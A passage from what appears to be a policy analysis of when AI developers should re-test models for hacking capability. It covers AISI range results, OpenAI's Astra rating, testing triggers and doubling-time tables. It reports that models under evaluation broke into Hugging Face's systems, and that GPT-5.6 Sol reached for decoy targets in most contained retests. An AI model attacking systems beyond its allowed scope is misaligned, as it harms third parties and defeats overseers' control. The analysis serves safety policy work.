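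AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development, which completed the company network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The industrial control system attack is better evidence of a jump, because the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed it before. AISI concluded that notable jumps can happen without a new release.

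A policy that requires tests only for new releases would have missed this change. A rule that requires tests after any further training would have caught it if the newer checkpoint had received more training, which seems likely. A rule limited to new training methods or sensitive fields might not have, but this is uncertain because neither Anthropic nor AISI has described how the two versions differed. A calendar rule would also have missed the change, because the two tests were far too close together.

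OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished the company network in 2 of 10 attempts and did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Mythos Preview had finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts, but ten attempts per model are too few to distinguish 2 successes from 3.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

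The best-documented case is that of Astra, an OpenAI model, and it began with an accident involving other models. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into the company's systems while running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI has said that Astra, which it was developing at the time, played no part.

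On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. Internal evaluations "over the past few days" had shown large advances in coding and hacking, and experts had added their own assessments. The evening before the announcement, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had rated all its earlier models High at most, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of them.

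OpenAI acted before it was certain. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. It also told the US administration that the release would be delayed, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Acting on "cannot rule out" works much like the safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy, because the developer adds safeguards while evaluators still disagree about the result.

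The confirmation came on 1 September, 25 days later. By then ExploitBench, one of the main benchmarks, was no longer informative. It asks a model to write working exploits for flaws that are already public, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the training data. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a replacement made from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this set, Astra was able to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

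ExploitBench can no longer serve as a baseline. The replacement solved the problem of leaked answers only for a while, since its 20 flaws are now public too. With only 20 tasks, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points if we treat the tasks as a random sample. This is precise enough to confirm a large jump but would be a weak basis for a trigger meant to detect moderate ones.

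Experts supplied the rest of the evidence. Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser. When the browser opened a single file, the attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control.

Outside tests agreed that capability had risen, but less clearly on the level. Irregular found only small differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (the model's name at release) on narrow tasks. Success rose from 94% to 100% in attacks on simulated networks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 51% to 52% in avoiding detection. A trigger that required a 20-point gain on these tasks would not have fired, although GPT-6 Astra achieved two and a half times as many objectives on real software as its predecessor.

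Irregular also reported that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's browser and operating system were hardened, so the two organisations evidently use the word differently. Finding unknown flaws does not separate High from Critical either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had already found several in widely used software and mobile devices, and OpenAI still rated it High. The distinction depended on how reliably a model could do such things against well-protected systems, which no single benchmark measured.

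### Zero Energy and the gap that an older test hid

AISI's hardest range separated Astra from its predecessor most clearly. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with separate networks for office work, administration and research. A model starts on an attacker's machine connected to the network, but has no password for any of the company's accounts. It must recover the stored password code of the research network's chief administrator account without any hints.

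| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

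GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier achieved the best result of the models AISI compared on "The Last Ones", the older 32-step range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, The Decoder reported. A developer that judged changes by that range would have had little room to see an improvement on Sol. On Zero Energy, the same improvement raised the success rate from zero to 100%. Neither range is a good measure of the improvement's size, because "The Last Ones" was nearly saturated and Zero Energy had only one objective.

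Success rates on Zero Energy then reached their maximum within a single generation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every run they finished, so a rule based on success rates would register no change between them, even though the newer model needed about 60% less money and time. A trigger that also tracked the cost per success would have caught this improvement, which matters a good deal to an attacker with many targets.

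The test depended on a large token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million, which AISI has used for its narrow tasks, would have cut off at least half of the runs.

AISI lists several reasons not to read the result as a forecast for real companies. Automated security software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A router error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. These points weaken the claim that Astra can take over a well-run network. They matter less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same advantages and still failed.

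### What prompted the August tests, and were they too late?

OpenAI has not said what prompted the evaluations in early August. None of its statements from that month or from 1 September mentions a compute multiple or a knowledge test. The announcement refers to OpenAI's "latest" internal evaluations of an upcoming model, which suggests that it had tested Astra before. Under its framework, OpenAI already had to evaluate any frontier model it planned to release, and since December it had assumed that each one might be dangerous. The August evaluations were therefore most likely routine. The Hugging Face attack may have made them more urgent, but nothing published establishes a link.

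The tests came early enough for OpenAI to act before the release. It found the problem at least 25 days before customers got the model, delayed the launch and restricted the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal coding agents and the largest reinforcement-learning runs, and had not covered every training run or other use in which a model had tools. The rating led OpenAI to require monitoring whenever Astra used a tool, starting on 7 August. If Astra had crossed the threshold in July, some of its work could have gone unmonitored for weeks. OpenAI has not published the results of earlier checkpoints, which would show how long the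 gap was.

The July attack is stronger evidence that a test just before release can come too late, because the models did the damage before any of that testing was complete. It also shows a risk of testing more often, because the attack happened during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI later recreated the situation with decoy targets. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. More frequent tests during training make sense only if the test environment can contain the model. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

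Training also continues after a test. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it published the Critical rating. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the September results could not cover them.

These events support two separate triggers during development. The first would require a small, contained set of hacking tasks at fixed points in each reinforcement-learning run, and the second a full cyber evaluation before employees could use the model widely with tools. OpenAI has moved part of the way by now putting Astra through an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. But an alignment evaluation tests whether a model is likely to misbehave, and gives little information about how much harm it could do if it did.

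### The replay

The table applies one version of each trigger to the five jumps. The compute rule fires when effective compute has risen fourfold since the previous model named. The post-training rule fires when developers use a new training method or train the model further in a sensitive field such as coding. The set-up rule fires when the model gets a new tool or a larger inference budget, and the capability rule fires when it clearly improves on general or coding benchmarks. "Unknown" means the necessary figures or dates are not public.

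| Jump | Compute | Post-training | Set-up | General capability | Knowledge screen | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Unknown; no, if based on pretraining loss | Yes | Yes | Only with a low threshold | Unknown | Yes at 3 months, no at 6 |
| Irregular's hard tasks, mid to late 2025 | Unknown | Probably | Yes, in part | Probably | Unknown | Yes at 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Unknown | Unknown | No | Probably | Unknown | No |
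| Mythos Preview to its later checkpoint | Unknown | Probably, if all further training counts | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Probably | No reported change | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The "yes" for Astra under general capability rests on OpenAI's own description. OpenAI reported significant advances in both coding and hacking, and introduced GPT-6 Astra as the best model for software engineering to date. The company has also said, in a statement about GPT-5.2-Codex quoted by VentureBeat, that general improvements tend to bring jumps in cybersecurity. The record fits this, though Codex-Max made a very large gain in hacking with only a modest general gain.

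Two columns are almost empty because developers published neither the compute ratios nor before-and-after knowledge scores for these models. The record therefore does not show that either trigger worked. Codex-Max is a partial exception, since OpenAI's loss figures show that at least one form of compute rule would have failed there. OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling much faster by 2026, so the same rule might have done better with Astra.

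A simpler rule would be to test every new frontier model before release. This would have covered Codex-Max, Mythos Preview and Astra without the need to measure how much had changed, and companies already do it for their leading models. The hard cases are the three in the record that this rule misses: a stronger checkpoint, a model used inside the company and a scaffold built by attackers.

Some of these verdicts rely on hindsight. The post-training trigger looks well chosen because OpenAI explained after its tests that compaction had mattered. In October 2025, compaction would have been one of many changes to training, and a reviewer deciding which ones deserved a full evaluation might have passed over it as a convenience for programmers.

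A bigger problem is that all five cases are jumps, so a rule that required a full evaluation every day would have caught them all. To estimate false alarms, we would also need a list of updates that produced no jump, and no developer publishes one. Companies also choose what to reveal, and they have the most reason to write about a jump when it is impressive or when they need to explain a delay. The record also leaves out dangerous changes that didn't trigger a test.

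Five cases would be too few to show how reliably a trigger catches jumps, even if they were a fair sample. A trigger that fired in all five could still have a true catch rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

### Doubling times against compute intervals

AISI's estimates of how fast the cyber time horizon doubles show how much capability could grow between two tests, which is another way to judge a re-testing rule. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, or about 2.9 months with a larger token budget.

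The next table assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which determines the waiting time under each compute rule. The last three columns give the factor by which the horizon would grow during that wait.

| Rule | Time between tests | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month clock | 3.0 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
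| Twofold compute | 3.6 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Six-month clock | 6.0 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Fourfold compute | 7.2 months | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| Sixfold compute | 9.3 months | 2.2 | 4.0 | 9.3 |

Suppose a developer wants a test before the horizon has doubled. On AISI's November estimate, the largest compute multiple that would have worked was about 4.6, so Anthropic's old fourfold rule would have been strict enough. Three months later, with the companies' rules unchanged, AISI's new estimate lowered the limit to about 2.5, and only OpenAI's original twofold rule would still have met it. With the larger token budget, the limit falls to about 1.7, below every multiple the three companies ever adopted.

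A rule based on physical compute does worse. If compute grows fivefold a year, a rule that requires a re-test after each fourfold increase would trigger one every 10.3 months. At the February rate, the horizon would grow more than fourfold in that time.

These comparisons treat progress as smooth and apply a trend for the whole field to a single company. Progress comes in steps, as it did with Mythos Preview, and AISI says its exponential curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The curve is also becoming harder to update, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks. When AISI removed its usual cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, it could not calculate a time horizon for either model.

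Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws. A developer relying on the earlier trend would have expected a model that capable around November 2026, but it arrived in April. That error is about as long as the interval between tests under a fourfold rule. Even an error of three months, the low end of Epoch AI's range, would have lasted a full quarterly testing cycle.

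One could just as easily overreact to these jumps. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview had really improved at exploiting flaws but was unsure how much better it had become at finding them, so a single figure of seven months overstates what is known about its hacking ability as a whole. In the spring, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Based on the Zero Energy results, AISI described a rapid advance since April, but that test only records whether a model takes over one network, which is not enough to estimate a new doubling time.

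A developer can still use a trend to set the latest acceptable date for the next test. It should not use the trend to postpone a test that another signal has triggered, because the models that matter most are those that reach a capability earlier than the trend predicts.
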